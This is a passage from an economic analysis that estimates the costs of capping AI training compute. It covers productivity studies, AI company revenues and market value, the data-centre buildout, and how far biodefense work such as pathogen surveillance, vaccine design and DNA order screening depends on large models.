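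More compute improved the quality of the work, however, mainly when the models worked alone. Experts' grades for that work rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the output of weak models and made the output of the strongest ones worse. As long as a person edits the result, then, better models mainly save time, and a cap would reduce quality only a little. A firm that lets AI finish the job alone would lose much more, since a 500-fold cut in compute would lower the score by about 1.4 points on Merali's scale, enough to take a 6 down to 4.6.

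The study's participants used a plain chat window, and their tasks were short. On tasks that required several steps with other software, each year of model progress saved less time, and the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Companies now use agents that work in a code base for hours, and the evidence is mixed on which models are needed for the gains from these agents.

Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. Their gain in commits held steady while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 replaced them. Developers who adopted GitHub's autocomplete tool in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same for months, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, caused most of the increase. But their data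 end in December 2025, so the estimate of the jump after Opus 4.5 uses about a month of data.

He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the same releases and couldn't. Each release coincided with a steep rise in use across the company, and when they tested an invented release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The best predictor of a developer's output was how much AI-written code that developer had already accumulated, which is partly circular because people who ship more also accumulate more. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so some of the gain may have come from running the models far more.

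The two readings imply very different losses from a freeze. If the gains come from practice and heavier use, developers would keep improving for years with the models that exist when it begins, but if the gains come from better models, they would level off within months. Both probably contribute, but no current evidence supports a precise split.

The effect of a rollback is easier to estimate. The 2022 version of GitHub's autocomplete used a descendant of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, well under MIRI's limit. Autocomplete raised software releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by another 20%. Developers who lost every model above the cap would therefore keep at least a third of the gain in releases. They would probably keep more, since a small model from 2025 is much better than a large one from 2020.

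Supporters of a cap sometimes point out that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only months. IFP's estimate for Chinese laboratories, which release many of the leading open models, fits that. The short lag shows that most of a frontier model's economic value soon becomes available from developers with much less compute. But those developers had a leader to copy, and under a cap there would be no new leader. Most of the strong open models, including DeepSeek-R1, also exceed MIRI's limit, so their success is evidence of what would be possible under a cap ten times higher.

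### Research as a special case

Faster research has a larger effect than faster office work because each discovery can keep raising output for years. Baily and colleagues think generative AI may be two kinds of technology that have lasting effects on growth, though they call the evidence suggestive. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, spread widely and prompt further inventions, while "inventions in the method of invention," such as the microscope, make research itself more efficient.

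A simple estimate of how much this could add assumes that research produces all long-run growth in total factor productivity, at 1% a year, and that AI can speed up half of a researcher's work, such as reading, coding and analysis, as much as it sped up Merali's tasks. The other half, such as running experiments, takes as long as before. With the sixfold row's lag, the capped world would do about 12% less research than the uncapped one in year ten, and all the research missed by then would lower its output by about 1.4%. If AI speeds up only a quarter of the work, the output loss is 0.5%. This loss comes on top of the 2% from ordinary tasks, and it would remain for some time after the cap ended because the missed discoveries would still have to be made.

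The calculation assumes that discoveries raise output immediately, which they don't, and that researchers can use everything AI produces. It also implies that total factor productivity should already be growing faster, but the San Francisco Fed's figure doesn't show this. The 1.4% therefore seems a generous estimate for a ten-year period, though the effect could be larger over thirty years.

The assumption about experiments matters least in mathematics, because mathematicians don't need laboratories. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems had already reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Graders can check contest answers against known solutions, but a specialist may need weeks to check a proof of an open problem.

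Software such as Lean can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in a formal language, which removes most of the work of checking. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. So an estimate of the loss depends more on whether the results developers announce have been formally checked or read by an independent expert than on how many there are. Without such checks, research would have the same problem as the company that He and colleagues studied, where AI wrote more than people could properly review.

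Mathematics is also a field where a large model may be essential. A weak model is still useful to a consultant if it saves ten minutes, but a model that can't find a proof contributes nothing to it. If scientific value depends on a few hard problems, science would lose more under a cap than we would estimate from Merali's smooth trend.

### Whether growth would accelerate sharply

The estimates so far are small because they assume that AI speeds up a limited set of tasks. In the Korea Times article *From AI boom to economic bust*, an Oxford-based writer argues that AI will do little more than that. The writer expects AI to have little effect on productivity in care, construction, hospitality and personal services. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so the writer argues that doubling their productivity would add only 20% to output.

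Spread over ten years, a 20% gain would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the recent rate of US productivity growth. Merali coincidentally presents the same 20% figure as evidence of large gains. But 20% is the most that doubling could add. If people want the output of law firms and care homes in fixed proportions, doubling adds about 11%, because some of the time lawyers save has to go into care work.

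The same article reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has predicted that US growth will rise to 10 to 15% a year. At 10%, the economy would be 2.6 times as large after ten years. If the work that AI didn't do stayed as slow as it is today, and was needed in fixed proportion to the rest, AI would have to take over about 61% of all work by cost, compared with 11% in the worked example. Robots would have to do much of that work, or AI would have to speed up research so much that the remaining human work also became far more productive. Neither is impossible, and Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration plausible before 2030 if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

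A cap would cost far more in that world. Suppose growth without a cap is 10% a year, with 8 points coming from AI, and the capped world trails by 6.6 years in year ten, as in the sixfold row. The capped world's output would be about 39% below the uncapped level, almost twenty times the 2% in the table. Adoption, profits and productivity figures up to mid-2026 fit the smaller estimate much better. But people still reviewed most of what AI produced in those years, and the case for rapid growth depends on that changing.

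## Estimating the lost revenue, investment and market value

AI has barely shown up in national productivity figures, but the companies that sell it have grown very fast. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue running at more than $100 billion a year, and their investors expect far more. Society's loss from a cap could be larger or smaller than these sums.

### Revenue and value to society

Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 is $30 better off. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and revenue figures don't include it. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. In online experiments, they asked people to choose between keeping the tools and taking money to give them up for a month. The average user wanted $98, and about 82 million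 adults used the tools. Such experiments are a rough guide to what people value, and more people use AI now. A freeze would not reduce this surplus immediately.

Much of the surplus goes to people who pay nothing. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. More than a billion people therefore use it free each week, and OpenAI earns only some advertising income from them.

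Revenue can also overstate the loss, because customers who can't buy a better model will spend the money on something else. Suppose a law firm would have paid $10,000 for an AI service but instead hires a contractor for the same price. If the contractor's work is worth $2,000 less to the firm, the loss is $2,000.

Companies also use up resources to earn their revenue. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent nearly $21 billion on chips, electricity, staff and other expenses. Society's gain from a product is roughly the consumer surplus plus the seller's profit, and OpenAI's profit is negative for now. Some of its spending goes toward future models, and a cap would save part of that.

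### What the companies earn and spend

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and that the company's quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections.

Anthropic published its listing documents on 26 October. They left the run rate blank, as Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) points out, but reported revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year. News coverage, including Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), led with the $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026. That loss is a poor guide to the business because about $72 billion of it came from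 revaluing notes and other securities that convert into shares, which rose in value as the company did.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Yearly rate | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $68 billion (third quarter × 4) |
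| Market value | $1.25 trillion (sought in current funding round) | $1.3 trillion (close on 19 November) |

The two yearly rates add up to $118 billion, but the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

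The largest buyers of AI hardware are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that run giant data centers. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports that the consultancy Capital Economics expects them to invest around $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Not all of this investment is for AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, and much of the rest was in warehouses and logistics.

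### Sales under a freeze and a rollback

Under a freeze, sales would at first continue as before, and the loss would come from growth that didn't happen. This estimate assumes that without a cap the combined $118 billion would have grown by 30% a year, well below its recent pace. It also assumes that the capped world trails by one year in year one and 4.2 years in year five, as in the sixfold row of the lag table. The loss then depends on how much of the growth needs better models and how much comes from more people using existing ones.

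| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue without a cap (assumed) | $153 billion | $438 billion |
| Freeze, if half the growth comes from wider use | $135 billion | $253 billion |
| Freeze, if all the growth needs better models | $118 billion | $146 billion |

The loss is therefore $19 billion to $35 billion in the first year and $185 billion to $290 billion in the fifth.

Competition could push revenue lower still. Under MIRI's rules nobody could train a new model as large as GPT-6 Astra, so the owners of existing large models would at first face no new rivals of that size. They would still compete with one another, and with no better model to offer, they would have to compete more on price. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that OpenAI has already cut prices to win customers. Once better methods let developers match the old frontier with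 10^24 FLOP, many companies could afford to train an equivalent model, and prices would fall toward the cost of running one. Sellers would lose that revenue, but customers would keep the money, so the price cuts would not be a loss to society as a whole.

Profits might even improve, since companies would save the cost of training larger models. Some investors made this argument when AI executives called for slower development in September. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) quotes Billy Leung of Global X, who thinks a slower pace would help the industry move from spending on building to making money from what it has built.

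Anthropic's plan depends on continued AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A cap that bound every company would reduce that danger, because the rivals couldn't use AI to improve AI either. ChinaTalk argues that even if only American companies slowed down, the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies.

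A rollback would be far worse for sellers, because nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell comes from models above 10^24 FLOP. They could offer smaller models, but anyone can already download some of those for free. If we assume they would lose 80 to 90% of their sales, they would immediately lose about $95 billion to $105 billion a year, and their customers would also lose most of their consumer surplus. In the sixfold case, sales could recover after about three and a half years, once new models matched Grok 4, though other companies might make those sales.

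Under a freeze, data center owners could switch their training chips to inference, so the chips would lose some value and inference would get cheaper. Under a rollback, there would be fewer models worth running, and many chips might sit idle while owners still had bills to pay. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth about $637 billion by Kahawatungu's count or roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's, and it has $131 billion on hand.

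### What the buildout adds to output

Estimates of AI spending's share of US growth in 2025 range from nothing to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Most of the disagreement is about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and subtract imports. In the newspaper's example, a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000 adds $500 to US output. Much the same applies to a data center, because roughly three-quarters of its cost is computer equipment, much of it made in Asia.

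Data published with a Federal Reserve staff note can reproduce much of the disagreement. The note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), estimates how much software, data centers, power facilities and computers contributed to growth in each quarter. Over the four quarters to March 2026, they contributed an average of 0.85 percentage points before subtracting imported computers and 0.58 after. Also leaving out software, much of which has nothing to do with AI, lowers the average to 0.24. If the economy grew by about 2%, these contributions were 42%, 29% and 12% of growth. The first is close to Bloomberg Economics' estimate of half, which appears in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, and the second is close to the common claim of about a quarter.

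The same note is probably the source of a CBS News report that Federal Reserve researchers had put AI-related spending at roughly 20% of US GDP. That would be more than $6 trillion a year, about seven times what Americans spend on data centers and the equipment inside them. Soto and colleagues measure contributions to growth, so CBS News most likely meant 20% of GDP growth.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used one of the Federal Reserve's forecasting models to estimate what the economy would look like without the AI boom (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went to imports and that the central bank would raise interest rates as demand grew, which holds back housing and other investment.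 Under these assumptions, the buildout alone raised output by about 0.3%. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, doubled the effect to about 0.6%, or some $200 billion a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, in NDTV | Share of growth over the past year | About half |
| Soto and colleagues, averaged over four quarters | Points added to yearly growth, after computer imports | 0.58 |
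| Capital Economics, in CBS News | Points added to growth in 2025 | About 0.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Spokesman-Review | Contribution to growth in 2025 | "Basically zero" |
| Furman, buildout alone | Level of output in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% higher |
| Furman, with the stock boom | Level of output in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.6% higher |

If a cap stopped the building and erased the gains in AI shares, Furman's simulation suggests that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, well short of a recession. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% yearly fall in AI spending would take about 0.1 points off growth. This is roughly consistent with Furman's figures, since a tenth of the $840 billion he says Americans spend on the buildout each year is 0.25% of GDP, and about 0.06% remains after subtracting the three-quarters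 that is imported.

A market crash would do more damage. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics thinks a 20% fall in the S&P 500 index of large American companies would cut GDP by about 1%. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, cites an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. I estimate that the index is worth around $68 trillion, so a 20% fall would cut spending by about $370 billion, or 1.1% of GDP, which supports Brown's figure. Chinn adds that a disorderly fall would raise uncertainty, which leads people to spend less.

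These estimates cover the effect of spending money on AI. They exclude the benefit of using it, which the previous section put at about 2% of output by year ten. If a cap stopped the hyperscalers from spending $300 billion on data centers, the builders, electricity and savings would be available for something else. Workers and suppliers would lose income while they switched to other work, but the lasting loss would be the return the data centers would have earned.

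That return could be very large if the companies have judged it correctly. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, Jessica and Jonathan Wachter assumed that firms build data centers until one more would earn no profit, then worked out what growth would justify current spending. Their scenarios imply that GDP would be 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030. But these figures reflect the companies' expectations, which could be wrong, and companies have overspent before, on railways and fiber-optic cable. Brown calculates that major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify their investment, which he considers very unlikely. If he is right, a cap would cost them less revenue than their investment implies.

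### The September market fall

An event study estimates the effect of a piece of news from how share prices move when the news comes out. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed. On Monday 14 September, Nvidia fell 3.36%, losing $176.6 billion in market value, and ASML fell 7.25%, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

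The Nasdaq index fell 0.56% that day, so about 2.8 points of Nvidia's fall, or $147 billion, was specific to the company. But the essay made a serious slowdown only somewhat more likely. If investors thought it raised the probability by 10 percentage points, the fall implies that a serious slowdown would cost Nvidia's shareholders ten times as much, about $1.5 trillion. If they thought it raised the probability by 30 points, the implied cost is about $0.5 trillion. Nobody measured the change in probability, so the fall doesn't show which figure is right.

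The day's share price falls are also weak evidence of what a compute cap would cost, because other events could have moved prices. Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) reports that oil had risen above $108 a barrel and that the Federal Reserve was about to decide on interest rates. American chip shares had already fallen 14% from their June peak, according to Burgess and colleagues. A change of $176.6 billion is also not unusual for Nvidia, which had gained $441.5 billion in one day in August after forecasting strong sales. Amodei's essay asked for slower development, not a compute cap, and some investors may have sold because it convinced them that AI was more dangerous than they had thought.

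Shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose while Nvidia's fell. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that investors had begun to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Sales lost by one company can be savings for another, and a list of the companies whose shares fell most leaves out those savings.

### Who would lose most, and how not to count it twice

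The imported equipment that makes the boom look small in US statistics is other countries' exports. By Furman's figures, above-trend spending on these imports is about 1% of US GDP, or some $330 billion a year. Taiwan's economy produces roughly $1 trillion a year, and although much of the equipment comes from elsewhere, a collapse in orders would hurt Taiwan far more than the United States. South Korea is also exposed, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory. Korean export prices for it rose by 28% between January 2025 and May 2026. A cap would probably reverse some of that rise, which would hurt Korean exporters but help people buying laptops.

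A hardwired pause would hurt chipmakers less, because they would receive orders for replacement chips. Lenders would be at risk under any cap that reduced demand for data centers. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) forecasts that the buildout will rely increasingly on debt, through arrangements that hide some of the risk. In The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, points out that the leases, debt and power commitments would remain even if demand for computing grew more slowly.

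Adding these losses together would count much of the same money several times, because each company in the supply chain reports it as revenue. When a business pays Anthropic, for example, Anthropic passes some of the money to a cloud company, which buys chips from Nvidia, which pays the factory in Taiwan that makes them.

Adding a company's lost profits to the fall in its market value would also count the same loss twice, because its market value depends on the future profits investors expect. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely and want a 10% return. The company is worth $100 billion. If a cap cuts its expected profit to $6 billion a year, its value falls to $60 billion. That $40 billion fall is the lost $4 billion a year expressed as a lump sum.

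Anthropic's value at the close of its first trading day was about 19 times its yearly revenue. If a freeze ended its growth and investors then valued it at five times revenue, a multiple I have assumed, it would lose about $1 trillion in market value. Most of that loss is the same forgone growth shown in the revenue table above, counted after costs and over many more years. Some of the lost value would also have come from charging customers high prices, and those customers would keep the money.

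## What AI adds to biodefense and how much of it needs large models

The losses estimated so far build up gradually over the years of a cap, but losses in biodefense, the protection of people against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, would come mostly in the year a dangerous new pathogen began to spread. Defenders would have to notice it, work out what it was and where it came from, and then design, test and manufacture vaccines and drugs. They can also make a deliberate outbreak less likely by screening orders for synthetic DNA. AI already helps with most of this work, mainly through specialized models that fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP and general-purpose models that a freeze would leave in use.

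### Detecting a new pathogen

Most surveillance laboratories use PCR, a test that looks for a genetic sequence chosen in advance. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but it can't find a virus whose sequence nobody has seen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can in principle pick up anything. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues report in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) that it costs more than PCR and usually takes at least several days. Viruses are particularly hard to find in wastewater, because most of the genetic material in it comes from bacteria, human cells and other organisms.

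The largest public collection of such data comes from CASPER, an American network that sequences sewage. Between December 2023 and December 2025 it gathered 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*. SecureBio Detection (2026), a nonprofit group that analyzes much of the data, reports that CASPER once detected measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people. It has now detected measles 21 times, though nobody knows how many cases it missed. Its fastest report of a detection so far reached a health department seven days after the sample was taken.

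The same group has collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston and found four seasonal coronaviruses and over a dozen types of rhinovirus, which causes colds. These results show that the method can find many known viruses without looking for any one of them. A truly new pathogen would be a harder test because it might resemble nothing in the databases.

AI has made the biggest measured difference in checking alerts. SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of sequences as suspicious, and experts used to examine every one. SecureBio now gives the flagged sequences to frontier models, along with a search tool for known genomes and written criteria, and the models settle the clear-cut cases. SecureBio Detection reports that this cut human review by about 80%, so the same staff could handle five times as many flags. It doesn't report how often the models get a case wrong. A freeze would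 let SecureBio keep using these models, but a rollback would send the work back to its experts.

BioWatch, the US government's system for detecting the release of biological agents in cities, often raised false alarms over harmless natural microbes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that this undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. Better sorting of alerts could therefore help preserve trust and speed up response, as well as save staff time.

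Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes a much larger American system in which frontier models would analyze billions of sequences a day. A specialized model might do some of that work. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from wastewater so that it would learn what sewage normally contains. By the standard approximation, one pass through that data took at most 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft would require permission for a run of that size but would not ban it. The model set records on benchmarks that include detecting human pathogens, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it would catch an outbreak sooner.

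Money currently limits detection more than models do. Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), from the group now called SecureBio Detection, puts the cost of sequencing at about $3 per billion letters. CASPER reads about 300 billion letters per sample, which costs roughly $900. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to pay for surveillance at about 1,500 sites, mostly with cheaper methods. Sequencing one sample a week from each site at CASPER's depth would cost about $70 million a year, not counting sample collection and analysis.

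The administration's whole request for genomic surveillance in the 2027 budget year also happens to be $70 million. Adalja and colleagues report that the CDC spent about $360 million a year from 2020 to 2025, which covered 45% of the population to some degree, and $155 million in 2026. If coverage fell in proportion to funding, about 290 sites would remain. No plausible cap on AI training would reduce American surveillance that much.

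AI can also forecast an outbreak once it has begun, though simple methods are hard to beat. During the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 90 research groups sent predictions to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Of the 27 models that took part consistently, only two-thirds did better than a naive baseline, and an average of many models was the most reliable. In 2025 Google researchers reported that a system built on the company's Gemini models had written 14 forecasting programs that beat the CDC's combined forecast of Covid hospitalizations on past data. The programs are small, so a health department could keep using them under a rollback, although it would lose the large model that wrote them.

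### Identifying the pathogen and its origin

Identifying a known pathogen mostly means comparing its sequence with a database. In November 2025 SecureBio found mumps downstream from an international airport. The sequence differed from circulating strains and from the American vaccine strain, but it exactly matched a vaccine strain used abroad, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveler. Making this identification required good reference data but not a large model.

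It is harder to tell whether somebody engineered a pathogen, and who did it. SecureBio's software looks for sequences that join pieces of DNA in ways that suggest engineering. According to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, it has found a harmless engineered virus in sewage that came from vaccine development at a site in the network.

Software that traces a pathogen to a region or a laboratory may deter attackers, and it gives them no help. Richard Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, considers this work especially valuable, but says the evidence would have to be strong enough to satisfy a court. In 2020 Ethan Alley and colleagues trained a neural network that picked the right laboratory from more than 1,300 candidates 70% of the time. They tested it on plasmids, small loops of DNA that scientists share openly, whereas an attacker would try to hide the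 source. The network was tiny by the standards of any proposed cap. More examples of the DNA that laboratories build would probably improve such tools more than extra compute would.

### How much of the 100 days is design

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants the world to be able to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and manufacturing at scale within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Governments in the G7 and G20 have endorsed this goal, called the 100 Days Mission. The first Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days from the release of the virus's genetic sequence. According to CEPI's *What will it take?*, a vaccine in 100 days would have arrived in April 2020, when just over 2 million cases had been recorded, instead of in December, when the total was almost 70 million.

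CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) divides the 100 days into about 30 to adapt a vaccine and make the first batches, 60 to test it and 10 to file for emergency approval. If scientists have already developed a prototype for a related virus, designing the new version could take two days, so even perfect design software could save only two of the 100 days.

Design matters more when the pathogen is unfamiliar. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* (Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues at CEPI, 2025) estimates the shortest time to emergency authorization in three situations. The estimates depend on how much scientists already know about the antigen, the part of a pathogen that a vaccine shows to the immune system.

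| Outbreak | What scientists have at the start | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pathogen | A vaccine candidate with known dose and safety | 100 days |
| Relative of a well-studied pathogen | An antigen, with limited safety data | 150 to 180 days |
| Unknown pathogen | No antigen | 200 to 230 days |
| Unknown pathogen, with AI helping to choose the antigen | Computer predictions and knowledge of other viruses | 150 to 180 days |

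AI could save about 50 days against an unknown pathogen. Some of that saving comes from accepting more risk, because manufacturers would start making trial doses before anyone had shown that the antigen provoked a useful immune response. Good predictions make that risk more reasonable to take, but governments still have to pay for the early manufacturing.

Between day 100 and day 326 of the Covid-19 pandemic, total recorded cases doubled about every 44 days on average. At that pace, a vaccine that came 50 days later would arrive after about 2.2 times as many cases. But a cap would remove only the part of the 50-day saving that depends on models above the limit. If we assume that part is a fifth, the vaccine would come 10 days later and total cases would be about 17% higher when it arrived. A future virus could spread much faster or slower than Covid.

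In *From pandemic to preparedness* (Lucera 2026), CEPI's director of strategy points out that the 100 days begin only after someone has detected and characterized the threat. A week saved by faster sequencing is worth as much as a week saved in design, and faster sequencing helps whatever the pathogen is.

### Designing vaccines and antibodies

The best way to shorten design in an emergency is to design antigens for each family of dangerous viruses beforehand, test them and keep them in a library. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* describes such a project for H5N1 bird flu, and similar progress on arenaviruses, the family that includes Lassa fever. CEPI expects that these antigens would let scientists create a vaccine against a new strain within days.

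A library makes a slowdown in AI less harmful, because researchers can use existing tools to fill it in the years between outbreaks. A cap would do most harm if a pathogen emerged from a family that the library didn't cover, or one for which current tools couldn't produce a good antigen.

AI has already produced some promising results for vaccines. Chan and colleagues describe ProteinDPO, a protein model that its developers adjusted using laboratory measurements of stability. It designed new versions of the main surface protein of H5N1, and the researchers confirmed in experiments that these were more stable. A vaccine with a stable antigen can show the immune system the right shape, but these were laboratory tests of a protein, several steps short of a vaccine trial.

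VaxSeer, from MIT, predicts which flu strains will spread and how well a vaccine would match them. Its developers compared its choices with the World Health Organization's over ten past seasons. For H3N2, one of the main types of seasonal flu, VaxSeer's choice would have matched the circulating viruses better in nine of the ten. ProteinDPO and VaxSeer are both specialized models, a kind that can be trained with well under 10^24 FLOP.

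In 2025, a team from Stanford and Biohub published an antibody project that used several copies of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o as a "virtual lab." The copies played different scientists and chose a set of specialized tools, including AlphaFold and a protein language model. The system designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against newer variants of the Covid virus. In laboratory tests, two of them bound better to recent variants and still bound strongly to the original virus. GPT-4o's training compute is undisclosed but almost certainly above 10^24 FLOP, while the tools that did the molecular design were far smaller. The team could repeat the whole project under a freeze, but under a rollback it would have to plan the work itself or with a weaker model.

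Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Chan and colleagues report that its designs bound 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods across seven targets, including the part of the Covid virus that attaches to human cells. Like the proteins designed with ESMFold2, these are still a long way from being drugs.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) finds that the 100-day target is not yet achievable in many areas. Funding for research on tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in 2024, with the steepest cuts to treatments. In 2025 the United States closed its network of antiviral drug discovery centers and Project NextGen, which was developing better Covid vaccines. The Secretariat wants governments to treat AI as a core tool partly because budgets are tight. That is a reason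 to think a cap would do more harm now than in a well-funded system, although AI can't replace a closed laboratory or fund a trial.

### Testing and manufacturing

Most of the 100 days goes to testing the vaccine in people and manufacturing it. An immune response usually takes 14 to 21 days to develop fully, so CEPI wants researchers to find earlier signs that a vaccine is working. AI could help find them. In 2022 CEPI thought the computing technology was fairly mature and the main limit was scientists' understanding of the immune system. Biological models have improved greatly since then, but they still have to be trained on measurements from people.

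Paperwork is a more immediate target for AI. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) describes how CEPI and the global health nonprofit PATH began in late 2025 to assess whether AI could speed up the drafting of trial protocols, which set out who takes part in a trial, what they receive and how researchers will judge the result. Today's general-purpose models can write long technical documents, so a freeze would probably do little to slow this work. A person would still have to check every dose and safety rule.

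The largest documented time savings have come from experience and preparation. Kim and colleagues report that developers cut the time needed to bring several Covid antibody treatments to clinical trials by 75% or more. This was possible because they had standard manufacturing processes and regulators had already approved more than 100 antibodies. During the 2024 Marburg outbreak in Rwanda, health workers began to receive an experimental vaccine within 10 days of the official declaration because the Sabin Vaccine Institute already had doses. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) likewise calls for standby factories, flexible finance and approval routes that regulators agree on in advance. A cap on AI training would not prevent any of these measures.

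### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies. Before filling an order, many of these companies run software that compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. DNA synthesis is one of the few points where a digital design has to become a physical object, so a good check there can stop a dangerous project whatever tools the customer used.

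AI can weaken DNA synthesis screening. Protein design software can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks very different from the original but may still do the same thing. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which thousands of these rewritten sequences got past screening software. According to Horvitz in *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies and developed a patch before they published.

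GlobalSpec reports that after the patch, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The 3% it missed is a reason to keep improving it, but doesn't mean 3% of attacks would succeed, because the sequences were computer predictions and it is unclear whether the proteins would work.

The patch updated databases and adjusted existing software, so it didn't depend on a model above any proposed limit. The next step may be harder. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks screeners will need to predict which entirely new proteins could be dangerous, with no known threat to compare them with. Specialized protein models are the natural tools for that, and most of them were trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. If larger ones turned out to be much better at predicting harmful functions, a medical exemption would need to cover screening as well as drug design.

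### Getting the tools to defenders

A better model protects people only if somebody uses it. Moulange complains that papers on biological AI often promise to transform pandemic preparedness when nobody has asked vaccine developers whether they need the tool. It may be no better than what they already have, or so badly documented that they would need a month to get it working. He wants the people building these tools to confirm that there is a need, give defenders early prototypes and measure how much the tool improves their work. SecureBio's alert review does well by these standards because the people who set it up were solving their own problem.

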